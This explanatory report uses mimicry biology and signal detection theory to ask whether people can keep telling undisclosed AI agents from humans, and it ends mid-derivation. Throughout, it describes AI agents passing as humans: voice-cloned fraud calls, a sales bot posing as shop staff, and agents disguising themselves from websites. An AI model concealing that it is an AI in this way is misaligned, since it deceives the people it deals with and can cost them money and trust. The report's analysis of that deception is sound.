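# Can people keep telling AI agents from humans when impersonation is cheap? What the biology of mimicry predicts

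## Who imitates whom, and what telling them apart means

In biology, mimicry is an evolved resemblance between one organism and another that misleads a third. Similarly, an AI agent (an AI system that converses or acts on someone's behalf over several steps) can now pass for a person when holding a phone call, answering a customer or filling in a web form, and each further attempt costs very little. Since the 1860s, biologists have studied when mimics remain detectable and who is harmed when they do not. Much of that work applies to AI agents that do not disclose what they are, but only if the parties in the biological cases are carefully matched to those in the AI cases.

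### A fly, a wasp and a bird

Many hoverflies have yellow and black stripes like those of wasps. They cannot sting and birds can eat them, but the resemblance protects them. Chittka and Osorio (2007), in *Cognitive Dimensions of Predator Responses to Imperfect Mimicry*, trace the evidence for this to 1935, when Mostler offered bees, wasps and their imitators to birds raised in a laboratory. The inexperienced birds attacked all of them and then learned to reject them. After an encounter with a wasp, they also avoided fairly crude imitations.

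The crudeness of the resemblance has long puzzled biologists, because people can tell many of these flies from wasps by their body shape and how they fly. But the fly only needs to fool birds. *How does viewing angle affect the perceived accuracy of Batesian mimicry* points out that most birds perceive ultraviolet patterns that humans cannot see. Chittka and Osorio also suggest that a bird in a hurry may do best to avoid anything that looks roughly like a wasp, even if a longer look would show whether it was one. So whether a resemblance is good enough depends on who is judging it, what they can perceive and how long they have to decide.

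In this story, the wasp is the original, the hoverfly is the mimic, and the bird is the receiver, which must decide which of the two it faces. Kikuchi and Pfennig use the same three roles in *Mimicry*, their annotated guide to the research, but like other biologists they call the original the "model". This report uses "original" to avoid confusion with AI models.

Biologists classify mimicry by who gains and who loses. The hoverfly is a Batesian mimic, named after Henry Walter Bates, who noticed in the Amazon that certain edible butterflies looked like toxic species and always lived in the same places as them. In 1862 he published his explanation that predators that avoid the toxic species also spare the edible one. The mimic gains, the receiver (the predator) loses a meal, and the original (the toxic species) also loses because the mimic dilutes the value of its warning (Casey, Massey and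 Mishra, 2020, *How Signaling Games Explain Mimicry at Many Levels*).

In aggressive mimicry, the mimic harms the receiver by resembling something the receiver welcomes. On coral reefs, fish let the bluestreak cleaner wrasse approach and clean them. The false cleanerfish (*Aspidontus taeniatus*) looks like this wrasse and bites pieces out of the fins of fish that let it come close. *The false cleanerfish relies on aggressive mimicry to bite fish fins* cites field observations in Okinawa in which the false cleanerfish fed mainly on tubeworms, and links the fin-biting to places where food on the sea bed is scarce.

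Müllerian mimicry has no victim. In 1878, Fritz Müller used a mathematical model to show that two toxic species both gain by looking alike, because predators then need to sample fewer of each before learning to stay away. The predators gain too, because the shared warning is true.

### The same parties in the AI case

When an AI agent passes as a person, the human is the original and the undisclosed agent is the mimic. The receiver is whoever has to decide which is which, such as a person on the telephone or a website meant to serve human visitors and keep automated ones out. Websites can detect how a visitor behaves. *FP-Agent* (2026), a study of AI agents that browse the web, found that the agents still typed, scrolled and moved the mouse in ways readily distinguishable from a human's.

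AI impersonation involves a fourth party that has no counterpart among the insects: the operator, the person or firm that runs the agent. A hoverfly's mimicry protects the hoverfly itself, whereas the gain from a successful AI impersonation goes to the operator. An operator weighs what an attempt costs against what a success brings in, and runs more agents when attempts become more profitable. *Mimetic AI Systems* (Bukingolts, 2025) similarly divides the parties into operator, target and audience. Its target is always someone or something with a name, such as a celebrity, a private individual or a fictional character, but an agent can also pass as human by imitating people in general.

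An AI agent that phones someone in the voice of a relative or a bank employee to ask for money is a false cleanerfish, because it exploits the trust people have in whoever it imitates. A hoverfly, by contrast, imitates something predators avoid. *AI Voices Now Talk Like People* (Stone, 2026) reports that the FBI counted 22,364 complaints in 2025 that mentioned AI, with losses of more than $893 million. Those figures cover more than undisclosed agents, however. *AI is making financial scams harder to spot* (Huffman, 2026) lists voice cloning, faked video endorsements and convincing written messages among the uses of AI in fraud, and a human criminal can direct all of them.

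As a milder case, suppose a sales bot poses as staff at a furniture shop. The chat window opens with a first name and a photograph, and the customer assumes that an employee is typing. The customer may be more patient and trusting than they would be with a program, and may buy a worse sofa as a result. If the advice is good, the customer loses very little. Either way, the structure is that of aggressive mimicry, because the bot benefits from being accepted as staff.

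Some cases are closer to Batesian mimicry. An agent that poses as a human visitor so that a website won't block it is protecting itself, much as a hoverfly does, and if it only looks up a train time, it does the website little harm. The cases that do the most damage to people are closer to aggressive mimicry.

The difference affects whether the receiver can avoid models and mimics alike. A bird can avoid everything striped and eat something else, but a reef fish with parasites needs a cleaner. Kikuchi and Pfennig report that Cheney and Côté found mimics of cleanerfish had more success against fish with parasites than against fish without them. People who need their bank, a doctor or companionship are in the same position as the fish with parasites.

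### What carries over from the wasp and the fly

Most of the mathematics of mimicry comes from work on Batesian cases, but two of the results also hold when the type of mimicry changes.

In both biological mimicry and AI impersonation, the receiver must decide on imperfect evidence and can make two kinds of mistake. A bird can attack a wasp and get stung, or spare a harmless fly and go hungry. Someone on the telephone can lose money by trusting a machine, or miss a genuine warning by hanging up on a real bank clerk. The harm from each mistake differs between the two cases, but the decision has the same form. The best choice depends on how well the available evidence separates originals from mimics, how common each is, and how much harm each mistake does. In the 1960s, biologists borrowed a method for analyzing such decisions, signal detection theory, from the study of perception. Kikuchi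 and Pfennig describe it as still one of the leading approaches in the field.

Mimics also harm originals in both Batesian and aggressive mimicry. When Batesian mimics become more abundant, predators are expected to attack both the mimic and the original more often, so *Optimal-Foraging Predator Favors Commensalistic Batesian Mimicry* describes the relationship as parasitic. The cuckoo finch, an African bird that lays its eggs in the nests of small birds called prinias, provides good evidence that the same happens under aggressive mimicry. The female cuckoo finch looks like the females of a harmless group of weaver birds that includes the bishops. In the experiments of *Evidence for aggressive mimicry in an adult brood parasitic bird*, prinias did not distinguish female cuckoo finches from female bishops. They were more aggressive towards both than towards the males, which look different,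 and they rejected more eggs after seeing either female near the nest.

The prinias treated the bishop as an enemy even though it had done nothing. Similarly, customers can hang up on a real bank clerk, and a suspicious employer can throw away a real applicant's letter. The prinias' stricter treatment of eggs also shows that their suspicion of a visitor affected a separate decision.

The type of mimicry does affect how originals respond. Theory predicts that originals should evolve away from their mimics to stay recognisable. Kikuchi and Pfennig knew of no natural system in which classical Batesian mimicry had produced this result, but they found that originals had responded more often to aggressive mimics. If AI impersonation is mostly aggressive, we should expect some response from humans.

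### Where the comparison fails

Mimicry in animals improves by mutation and selection over many generations. Engineers design AI agents and update them within months, and when an agent fails they can often find out why. *Synthetic Counteradaptation* (Frisch, Kay and Tomei, 2025) separates slow genetic adaptation from adaptation through tactics and technology. A recent example of the second kind is a voice model that the payments company Block announced in October 2026 but has not yet opened to the public. AI voices tend to pause before they answer, but this model listens and talks at the same time and so, Stone reports, doesn't need to. People also learn quickly. Frisch and colleagues describe how researchers trained an AI system to find a weakness in Go programs that play better than any human, then taught amateurs to exploit it and win.

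AI models also learn directly from the output of the people they imitate. A hoverfly lineage comes to resemble wasps by trial and error, without access to whatever makes a wasp look like a wasp. A language model is trained on an enormous body of human writing. As Bukingolts explains, it picks up basic patterns of human expression from this writing, such as grammar and narrative voice, whether or not anyone meant it to impersonate people. This weakens one of the original's natural defences, which is to grow less like its imitator. If people began to write differently to distinguish themselves from machines, the new style would soon appear in the training data.

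Human receivers can use tools and pass laws, whereas a bird has no way to certify real wasps or penalise the flies that imitate them. Humans are also both originals and receivers, so the people who want to be recognised and the people who want to recognise them can agree on a method. The first two differences suggest that a forecast taken straight from biology will overestimate how well receivers do, but this third difference suggests it will underestimate them. Which effect is larger is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between voices, prose and web traffic.

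### Three questions that people run together

When people ask whether a message or call is real, they can mean at least three things: whether a human is on the other end, whether the sender or caller is who they claim to be, or whether AI helped produce the words. These questions can have different answers for the same message or call.

| Case | Is it a human? | Is it the person it claims to be? | Did AI help produce the words? |
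|---|---|---|---|
| A fraudster telephones in person, posing as bank staff | Yes | No | No |
| An AI agent telephones in a grandson's cloned voice | No | No | Yes |
| A colleague sends an email that an AI tool has polished | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An AI agent answers messages in a friend's name, with the friend's consent | No | No, though the friend approved it | Yes |

An AI system can pass as human but fail to pass as a particular person. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which interrogators judged GPT-4.5, a language model instructed to play a persona, to be human in 73% of conversations. It also cites research in which imitations of one volunteer, built from a decade of private messages, failed with acquaintances but did far better with strangers. In the paper's own experiment, an interrogator chatted with a friend or colleague and with an impersonator,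 and had to say which was the real one. When the impersonator was an AI system built on ten years of one author's messages, interrogators picked the author in 13 of 20 rounds. When the system and the author's friends both pretended to be the author, interrogators picked the system as the author in 7 of 10 rounds. With so few rounds, neither result differs reliably from chance, so the experiment doesn't establish how well AI can imitate a particular person to those who know them.

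Remedies also differ in which of the two questions they answer. A family password exposes a caller posing as a grandson, whether the caller is a machine or a man in a call centre, so it tests who is calling but not whether the caller is human.

The third question has the least to do with deception. *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) distinguishes "who" is communicating from "how", and counts autocomplete and similar writing aids as early versions of systems that write on a person's behalf. Someone who accepts a suggested sentence is still the sender. Detecting AI-assisted prose therefore does little to show whether a human sent it, although people often use detectors for that purpose.

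The first question, whether a human is there at all, is the one on which the comparison with mimicry bears.

### What it would mean for the difference to last

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave an early warning in *The Problem with Counterfeit People* (2023), an essay for *The Atlantic*. He called AI systems that pass for people the most dangerous artifacts in human history and added that these weapons, unlike nuclear bombs, can reproduce. *Counterfeit digital persons* (Schliesser, 2023) notes that the historian Yuval Noah Harari had already published a similar warning in the *Economist*. Dennett argued, in passages quoted at length in Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*, that democracy needs the informed consent of the governed, and that whoever commands enough counterfeit people can manufacture that consent by capturing attention and playing on fears. Alternatively, he warned, people may stop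 paying attention to anyone.

Dennett wanted the law to forbid both making counterfeit people and passing them on, as it does with counterfeit money, and he adopted Harari's demand that AI disclose that it is AI. Developers would be liable for misuse, and anyone who removed a watermark would face severe penalties. He modelled the watermark on the EURion constellation, a pattern that protects most of the world's currencies. Genuine banknotes carry that pattern, and copying machines that detect it will not copy them. The comparison is of limited help because Dennett's watermark would instead have to appear on the counterfeits, whose makers have a strong incentive to leave it off.

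Readers who doubt Dennett's other points can still accept that counterfeit people would destroy a great deal of trust, even if everyone learned reliable ways to expose them. A test of whether humans and agents remain distinguishable must therefore also count what happens to the humans. Distinguishability is stable if receivers still accept most humans and turn away most undisclosed agents as impersonation gets cheaper. Both conditions are necessary, because a website could stop every agent by blocking every visitor, and a person could accept every human caller by believing everyone who calls.

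The definition is less strict than what game theorists call a separating equilibrium, in which, as Casey and colleagues explain, a specific signal leads to a specific action and accurately indicates who sent it. It allows for some agents getting through and some people being wrongly refused. The acceptable number of these errors depends on the setting, and will be different for a bank than for a discussion forum. The definition also doesn't require any single giveaway to last. The pause on the telephone can disappear without much harm if receivers have something better to go on by then.

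## How a receiver decides whom to accept

Someone deciding whether a telephone caller is human has only imperfect evidence, such as the timing of the caller's replies. Signal detection theory gives a simple way to calculate the best policy for this receiver and the mistakes that policy will produce.

### Two overlapping curves

Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, traces the idea to Gustav Fechner, who proposed in 1860 that random noise in the nervous system makes the same weight feel a little heavier on some occasions than on others. Someone who repeatedly compares a 20-gram weight with an 18-gram one will therefore sometimes judge the lighter one to be heavier because it actually feels heavier, not because they are guessing.

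The same reasoning applies to callers. Suppose a receiver could score every caller on how human they seem. Humans would score higher than AI agents on average, but scores would vary within both groups, and a tired, curt human might score below a fluent machine. In the simplest version of the theory, each group's scores form a bell curve (a normal distribution), and the two curves have the same width. Discriminability, written d' ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. At d' = 0 the curves coincide, so the score can't help tell the groups apart. At d' = 1 the curves overlap heavily, and at d' = 3 only a little.

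Sumner and Sumner (2020), in *Signal detection*, point out that d' depends on both how different the two groups are and how clearly the receiver perceives the difference. Better software on the receiver's side could therefore raise d' even if AI agents did not change.

The receiver still has to choose an acceptance threshold, the lowest score it will accept. As long as the curves overlap, the receiver will accept some AIs that score above the threshold and refuse some humans who score below it. Raising the threshold lets in fewer AIs but turns away more humans, and lowering it does the reverse. Only a larger d' allows the receiver to make fewer mistakes of both kinds.

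Neither error rate alone therefore measures how well a receiver can tell the two groups apart. In Wixted's example, two people try to say which faces they have seen before. One recognises 84% of the old faces but also claims to recognise 16% of the new ones. The other recognises 98% of the old faces but also claims to recognise 50% of the new ones. The first person is right more often overall (84% against 74%), yet both have a d' of 2, and the second simply has a lower threshold. For callers, d' is the share of humans accepted minus the share of AIs accepted, after each share is converted into standard deviations. So a finding that people took an AI for a human 60% of the time means little until we know how often the same people accepted real humans. An experimenter can also avoid the problem by presenting a human and an AI together and asking which is which.

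Honeybee guards at the hive entrance accepted 81% of their nestmates and 13% of strangers, a d' of about 2. Guards tested in plastic arenas away from the hive accepted more strangers. That could mean they had become more lenient or worse at recognising strangers. Sumner and Sumner used both acceptance rates to check, and found signs of both changes.

### Where the threshold should go

*Batesian mimicry and signal detection theory* (Oaten, Pearce and Smyth, 1975) applied the theory to harmless species that look like harmful ones. In 1989 the biologist Kern Reeve built acceptance-threshold models for animals that have to recognise members of their own species, such as nestmates or mates. In these models the best threshold depends on how often the animal meets desirable and undesirable visitors and on how much harm each kind of mistake does. *The action component of recognition systems* (Liebert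 and Starks, 2004) extended Reeve's framework to recognition between species and between living and nonliving things, an extension needed to apply it to AI agents.

The best threshold is easy to derive. Put the peak of the AI curve at 0 and the peak of the human curve at d'. Let p be the share of callers that are AIs, L the loss from accepting an AI, and G the gain from accepting a human, and count a refusal as zero. (If refusing a human does positive harm, as when someone hangs up on a genuine fraud warning, that harm belongs in G.) At a score of x, the human curve is e^(d'x − d'²/2) times as high as the AI curve. Accepting a caller with that score pays on average if

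(1 − p) × G × e^(d'x − d'²/2) > p × L

Dividing both sides by (1 − p)G, taking logarithms and solving for x shows that the receiver should accept every caller who scores above

c = d'/2 + ln(B)/d', where B = pL / ((1 − p)G)

The term d'/2 is the midpoint between the two peaks. B is the ratio of what the receiver would lose by accepting every AI to what it would gain by accepting every human. When the two are equal, B is 1, its logarithm is 0 and the threshold is at the midpoint. When AIs are more common or do more damage, B rises and the threshold moves up. The second term is divided by d', so the same B moves the threshold further from the midpoint when the evidence is poor. A receiver that can hardly tell callers apart has to rely mostly on what it knows about callers in general.

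### First the deceived, then the refused

Suppose that accepting an AI costs exactly as much as accepting a human brings in (L = G). The best threshold then produces these results:

| d' | Share of callers that are AIs | Humans accepted | AIs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 99.7% | 95.5% |
| 1 | 50% | 69% | 31% |
| 1 | 90% | 4.5% | 0.35% |
| 3 | 10% | 98.7% | 22% |
| 3 | 50% | 93% | 7% |
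| 3 | 90% | 78% | 1.3% |

When d' = 1 and one caller in ten is an AI, a receiver does best by accepting almost everyone. Out of 1,000 callers, it accepts 897 of the 900 humans and about 96 of the 100 AIs. A stricter receiver would lose more by turning away humans than it gained by stopping AIs. When nine callers in ten are AIs, a receiver with the same evidence should refuse nearly everyone. It then accepts only about 3 of the 900 AIs, but also only 4 or 5 of the 100 humans. As AIs become more common, the harm from low discriminability therefore shifts from deceived receivers to refused humans.

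This makes the number of successful deceptions a poor measure of how well the receiver is doing. At d' = 1, as the share of AIs grows, the number rises from about 96 per 1,000 callers to a peak of about 190, when roughly a third of callers are AIs, and then falls to 3. By then the receiver has stopped talking to almost everyone and is no better at telling the groups apart, but someone who counted only deceptions would see a great improvement.

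Lynn (2005), in *Learning to avoid aposematic prey*, used the same rise and fall to explain a puzzling result. In three experiments, birds learning to avoid unpalatable, conspicuous prey attacked more of them when they were common, whereas the usual theories of learning predicted a constant or falling number. Lynn's explanation is that birds can be lenient when bad prey are rare, because they meet too few to make many mistakes. As bad prey become more common, the birds make more mistakes, which is the rise the experiments support. Lynn predicts that the number falls again once the birds become strict enough, but the experiments don't show this.

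With a higher discriminability of d' = 3, the receiver can still accept 78% of humans when nine callers in ten are AIs. We call distinguishability stable when the receiver accepts most humans and turns away most undisclosed agents. If "most" means more than half, the threshold has to lie between the two peaks, which happens only when ln(B) is between −d'²/2 and d'²/2. With equal stakes, the share of AIs has to be between about 38% and 62% at d' = 1, but it can be between about 1% and 99% at d' = 3. If the stakes are also equal and 90% of callers are AIs, the receiver needs a d' of at least 2.1.

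B depends as much on the stakes as on the proportion of AIs. If accepting an AI does 81 times as much harm as accepting a human does good, a receiver should be as strict when 10% of callers are AIs as it would be if 90% were AIs and the harm and good were equal. Someone who could lose their savings to a fake bank clerk may therefore do best to hang up on nearly everyone who claims to be calling from the bank, even if nine in ten are genuine. In settings like this, humans can start being refused long before AI agents are common, while a discussion forum with little to lose may keep accepting most people for much longer.

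### Warblers and cuckoos

Some of the best evidence on whether real receivers adjust their thresholds in this way comes from birds that cuckoos parasitize. A common cuckoo lays its egg in another bird's nest, and the chick usually evicts the host's own young. The host can throw out an egg that looks wrong, but if the cuckoo's egg is a good match, the host may throw out one of its own by mistake.

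Davies, Brooke and Kacelnik (1996), in *Recognition errors and probability of parasitism*, estimated what reed warblers gain and lose by accepting or rejecting an egg, based on how the birds responded to model eggs. They calculated that the warblers should accept a well-matched egg unless cuckoos parasitise more than a threshold share of nests, which they put at 19% to 41%. In Britain, cuckoos parasitised an average of 6% of nests, and the warblers tended to accept well-matched eggs, but they usually rejected them when they saw a cuckoo at the nest.

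When impostors are rare, a bird can do better by accepting every egg, even though a cuckoo egg could mean losing the whole brood. This is because even very occasional rejections of its own eggs outweigh the benefit of catching a cuckoo's. *Phenotypic plasticity in Reed Warbler defence against brood parasitism* (Lindholm 1999) gives a calculation for reed warblers, which rejected a well-matched cuckoo egg from parasitised nests only 19% of the time. With 1% of nests parasitised and four eggs in a clutch, a warbler that tries to reject cuckoo eggs will do worse than one that accepts every egg if it mistakenly throws out one of its own in more than about 0.5% of unparasitised nests.

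Lindholm also placed model cuckoo eggs in the nests of four British populations, where the rate of parasitism ranged from 0% to 9%. The birds rejected more of the model eggs where parasitism was more common. Genetic differences are an unlikely explanation, since young reed warblers settle nearly 50 km from their birthplace on average and the populations mix. Birds at unparasitised sites could recognise an odd egg but were less willing to put effort into rejecting it. Some pecked hard at the solid model egg, up to 100 times in half an hour, and many of these birds then kept it. When Lindholm instead painted one of the birds' own eggs brown, which made an odd egg that was easier to break, the warblers at one of these sites rejected it significantly more often than the model egg.

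The evidence on what makes a warbler more likely to reject eggs is mixed. Lindholm found that a stuffed cuckoo at the nest did not increase rejection at two sites with no parasitism at the time, although it had in earlier work at a parasitised site. Štětková, Šulc and colleagues, in *Egg mimicry, not the sight of a common cuckoo, is the cue*, filmed 70 parasitised nests of a related species, the great reed warbler, in the Czech Republic. Hosts rejected 20 of 49 eggs when they had seen the cuckoo lay and 6 of 21 when they had not, a difference well within chance. Rejection did become more likely when the egg's background colour didn't match that of the host's own eggs.

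This result counts against the idea that seeing a cuckoo reliably triggers rejection, but less strongly than it first appears. The sample is so small that a sighting could have raised the odds of rejection fivefold or halved them. Cuckoos also parasitised 76.5% of nests in the area on average, so the risk was high whether or not a host had seen one. It is harder to explain why the hosts accepted 44 of the 70 cuckoo eggs despite that risk.

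Tests on other animals broadly support the theory. Scharf, Suarez and colleagues (2020), in *The evolution of conspecific acceptance threshold models*, reviewed 361 papers that cited Reeve's work and found 45 that drew a specific prediction from the models. The results agreed with the prediction in 79.5% of these, partly agreed in 11.4% and disagreed in 9.1%. Honeybees, for example, accept both nestmates and strangers more readily when nectar is plentiful and robbery harms the colony less. Male swordtail fish leave female-like males alone when real females are common and such mimics are rare.

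There are reasons to be cautious about the 79.5% figure. Reeve co-wrote the review, and he and his co-authors say it is not a formal meta-analysis. In 43.2% of the tests, the animals' cues changed along with their thresholds, so the change in thresholds may not fully explain the results. The tests also focus mainly on one of Reeve's six models, in which a guard accepts or rejects visitors as they arrive. This matters less for AI impersonation, because a person answering the phone is in much the same position as the guard.

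### How people set their thresholds

The formula gives the best threshold for a receiver that already knows p, d' and the stakes. People usually have to learn these values from experience. *Signal detection models as contextual bandits* (Sherratt and O'Neill, 2023), which derives the same threshold in different notation, tested how well they do so. Its 36 volunteers, mostly biology students, saw a series of 50 grey discs. They earned a point for accepting a good disc, lost a point for accepting a bad one, and got nothing for rejecting a disc. Good and bad discs differed in average shade, with a d' of 1 or 3, and either 30% or 70% of the discs were good. Nobody told the volunteers that shade mattered.

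The volunteers did better than chance but earned significantly less than they would have with the best threshold. Over the whole experiment, the rule that best predicted their choices was one in which the chance of acceptance rises smoothly with the expected payoff. But when Sherratt and O'Neill looked at the four conditions separately, a cruder rule best predicted choices in three of them. Under this rule, the receiver sets the threshold halfway between the average good disc and the average bad disc accepted so far, and ignores how common each kind is.

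One of those three conditions combined a d' of 1 with 70% bad discs, which is the closest of the four to a world with many convincing AIs. In that condition, a receiver that kept its threshold at the true midpoint would accept about 207 good discs and 216 bad ones out of every 1,000, and would lose points overall. With the best threshold, it would accept 109 good and 62 bad and finish 47 points ahead. Each condition had only eight to ten volunteers, so the result is suggestive at most. If it holds more widely, people will be too slow to become suspicious as impersonation spreads, so more of them will be deceived than the formula predicts, and they will turn away fewer humans than it predicts.

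The volunteers learned whether a disc was good or bad only if they accepted it, which is another difficulty that telephone users share. Someone who trusts a false bank clerk will probably find out, but someone who hangs up on a real one may never know. A receiver that is too strict therefore gets much less information to correct its mistakes than one that is too lenient.

### Where the simple model fails

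Rating how human a caller seems with a single score is a simplification, because callers differ in voice, wording and timing, and receivers have to combine these somehow. Kikuchi, Malick and colleagues (2015), in *An empirical test of 2-dimensional signal detection theory applied to Batesian mimicry*, asked people to distinguish computer-generated mimics, which were profitable to attack, from unprofitable originals. When the prey differed only in size or only in colour, people could use the difference. When both varied, two-dimensional signal detection theory described their choices poorly. They gave colour more weight than was optimal, possibly because they believed it was more reliable, and different people used different strategies. If listeners likewise put too much weight on, say, a natural-sounding voice, an AI agent that gets the voice right will pass as human more often than its overall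 resemblance to a human would suggest.

Receivers may also look for deviations in only one direction. *Signal detection and optimal acceptance thresholds in avian brood parasite–host systems* (Ruiz-Raya and Soler, 2020) describes thrushes that reject eggs browner than their own but tolerate eggs that are more blue-green by the same amount. A person who has learned to distrust overly polished prose would similarly miss an agent that writes carelessly.

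The assumption that both curves have the same width also matters. Sumner and Sumner found that it fitted data on carpenter ants reasonably well, but it may not hold for humans and AI agents. If humans vary more than agents do, very high and very low scores both suggest a human, and the best policy needs two thresholds instead of one.

In the simple model, the receiver looks once and decides, but many animals take a second look when they are unsure. *Avian predators taste reject mimetic prey in relation to their signal reliability* (2022) found that birds were most likely to taste prey and then reject it when mimics made up 40% or 60% of the total, and least likely when mimics were rare or very common. The formula likewise implies that evidence is most valuable when the mix is close to even. With equal stakes and d' = 1, using the evidence instead of ignoring it is worth about 190 times G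 per 1,000 callers when half are AIs, but about 1.3 times G when 10% or 90% are. People can also check further by asking another question or ringing back on a known number, which takes more time but raises d' for that caller.

Mimics can also interfere with the decision itself. Scharf and colleagues describe a paper wasp that should have become stricter when another species parasitised its nests, but instead wrongly accepted more intruders and rejected more nestmates. Both errors can rise together if d' falls, but not if only the threshold shifts, and the parasite may be manipulating the wasps' ability to recognise each other. Great spotted cuckoos use force. According to Ruiz-Raya and Soler, they destroy the clutches of magpies that have thrown out a cuckoo egg, and the magpies then accept more cuckoo eggs in later nesting attempts. In the formula, this punishment reduces L, the amount by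 which accepting a mimic is worse than refusing it.

Finally, the formula covers a single decision with fixed p and d', and models of repeated encounters can reverse some of its predictions. With AI agents, neither p nor d' is likely to stay fixed for long. An operator that profits from impersonation can run more agents, which raises p, or more convincing ones, which lowers d'.

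## What happens when impersonation becomes cheap and common

The share of AI agents among callers depends on how successful the agents are, which in turn depends on how common they are. Biologists call this frequency dependence, and theory predicts that mimics do best when they are rare.

### Field tests with snakes, butterflies and fish

Coral snakes are venomous and have bright rings of red, black and yellow or white. Some harmless kingsnakes have similar rings, and a few of them live in places without coral snakes. David Pfennig, William Harcombe and Karin Pfennig used this fact in a field experiment, published in *Nature* in 2001. They put out about 1,200 snakes of soft modelling clay, which kept the tooth marks of any animal that bit them. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *Snakes faking dangerous colors are protected only in coral snake habitat* (2001), they used 24 sites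 in Arizona, 14 with coral snakes, and 16 in the Carolinas, eight with coral snakes.

Each set had one replica with a kingsnake's rings, one with the same colours in lengthwise stripes and one in plain brown. The striped replica tested whether predators just avoid bright colours. Karin Pfennig scored the bites without knowing where each replica had been. Predators attacking at random would have made a third of their attacks on the ringed replicas. Endeavors, the University of North Carolina's research magazine, reports that the ringed replicas in Arizona received about 13% of attacks where coral snakes lived and about 50% where they did not. It gives 65% for North Carolina sites without coral snakes. Wong's *Snake Study Supports Survival of the Mimics* quotes David Pfennig as saying that the ringed replicas in the Carolinas received about 50% of attacks where there were no coral snakes and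 6% where there were. The two accounts give different figures for the Carolinas, but both show a large effect.

Attacks on the ringed replicas also rose gradually towards the north and at higher altitudes, where coral snakes become rarer, so the protection weakened well before the point where the snakes disappear. The predators had probably not learned to avoid the pattern from experience, since a coral snake's bite can kill. Pfennig thinks they inherit the avoidance. If so, they adjust over generations.

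This experiment compared places with different numbers of originals rather than adding mimics, and the simulation in *Optimal-Foraging Predator Favors Commensalistic Batesian Mimicry* suggests that the difference matters. In the simulation, the absolute number of originals determined how well both species were protected, and extra mimics often did the originals no harm. Earlier experiments had kept the total number of prey constant, so each added mimic meant one fewer original. Adding an AI agent doesn't reduce the number of humans, but someone judging a single caller still has to use the ratio of agents to humans, because it determines the odds that the caller is an AI.

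Two other field studies examined the effect of relative numbers. *Frequency dependence shapes the adaptive landscape of imperfect batesian mimicry* used artificial butterflies to compare how predators treated an apparently toxic species and its mimic. In Ecuador, where the original was much more common than the mimic, predators spared both equally. In Costa Rica, where the two were about equally common, predators attacked the mimic more. Shine, Brown and Goiran (2022), in *Frequency-dependent Batesian mimicry maintains colour polymorphism in a sea snake population*, counted harmless sea snakes of three colour forms over 18 years. Each form gained more new members in years when it was unusually rare and fewer when unusually common.

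The closest parallel to a fraudulent AI agent is the bluestriped fangblenny, a reef fish that resembles young cleaner wrasse and tears flesh and scales from fish that let it approach. Cheney and Côté (2005), in *Frequency-dependent success of aggressive mimics in a cleaning symbiosis*, found that its attacks succeeded more often where fangblennies were rarer relative to the cleaners, and also on reefs with more potential victims. They suggest that on a crowded reef each victim meets a mimic too seldom to learn to avoid it. Telephone fraudsters also have a very large number of potential victims, and if they call each person only once, nobody gets a chance to learn from experience. Unlike reef fish, however, people can be warned by their bank.

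The harm that mimics do to originals is easiest to calculate if the resemblance is perfect. In the model from *Survival benefits in mimicry* (Mikaberidze and Haque, 2008), predators that never forget end up attacking both species at the average of the rates they would have learned for each separately, weighted by abundance. Suppose a predator would learn to attack 10% of the originals it meets and 70% of the mimics if it could tell them apart. If it can't, and the two are equally common, it attacks 40% of both. With nine mimics to every original, it attacks 64% of both. In this model, originals can gain from being copied only temporarily, or if predators forget quickly and the mimics are almost as well defended as the originals.

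### Where the numbers matter less

Bees provide the clearest evidence against a strong effect of frequency. Russell, Kikuchi and colleagues (2020), in *Sensory bias and signal detection trade-offs maintain intersexual floral mimicry*, studied bumblebees on a begonia whose male flowers offer pollen and whose similar-looking female flowers offer none. Inexperienced bees preferred the female flowers at first but quickly learned to avoid them. Changing the proportions of male and female flowers made only a marginal difference. In *Effects of model-mimic frequency on insect visitation and plant reproduction*, honeybees on another begonia also avoided the unrewarding flowers whatever the ratio.

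Russell and colleagues consider their result contrary to signal detection theory. The conflict may be smaller if the bees could tell the flowers apart fairly well, because the threshold formula predicts that the share of mimics has a large effect only when mimics and originals are hard to distinguish (low d'). With equal stakes, raising the share of mimics from 30% to 70% cuts the acceptance of originals from 91% to 36% at d' = 1, but only from 96% to 89% at d' = 3. The bees may also have followed a fixed rule regardless of how common mimics were, as many of Sherratt and O'Neill's volunteers seem to have done with grey discs.

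Holen and Sherratt (2020) reviewed models in which a receiver meets candidates one after another and its response to each affects its chances with the next. In these models, a greater risk of meeting an undesirable candidate can make receivers either less or more accepting. They can become more accepting only if undesirable candidates are worse than the alternatives but not harmful in themselves.

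For example, suppose a reader takes 15 minutes to find a short story and an hour to read it, and that a good story is worth 10 points and a dull machine-written one 4. If half the stories are good, a reader who skips the dull ones gets 6.7 points an hour, compared with 5.6 for one who reads everything. If only one in ten is good, skipping gets 2.9 points an hour and reading everything gets 3.7, because good stories now take so long to find that the reader does better by reading the dull ones too.

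Fraud is harmful in itself, so more fraudulent calls should still make people stricter. Undisclosed agents that are only second-rate, such as a sales bot that gives passable advice, could instead become more acceptable as they spread, and nothing would then discourage operators from adding more.

How common mimics are can also matter less than what a predator stands to lose or gain. Howarth et al. (2004) cite research in which mimics keep some protection at almost any abundance, depending on what a predator risks by attacking an original and gains by attacking a mimic. Similarly, a patient waiting for a call about a transplant will answer every unknown number, no matter how many of the callers are machines.

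How well an observer can tell mimics from the species they resemble may depend on how common each is. In *Predator decision-making shapes the dynamics and stability of mimicry systems* (*Journal of Animal Ecology*, 2026), Sun and Ke simulated predators to which the two species seemed more or less similar depending on their relative abundance. This led the predators to attack poor mimics less, which helped to stabilise the populations. Mimics also became more abundant when the resemblance was moderate. If human perception works at all like this, people's ability to tell agents from humans (d') will shift as agents multiply, even if the agents stay the same, but nobody has established in which direction.

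### How many agents operators will run

Hoverflies multiply by breeding, but the number of AI agents depends on whether running another one is profitable. The calculation below combines the decision to run another agent with the receiver's threshold. It is an illustration made for this report, not a published result.

Suppose each attempt at impersonation costs the operator k and each success brings in b. If receivers accept an agent with probability a, an attempt earns ab − k on average, so adding agents pays as long as a is greater than the cost ratio k/b. But more agents mean a larger share p of AIs among callers. Receivers respond by raising their threshold, and a falls. Operators stop adding agents when

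a = k/b

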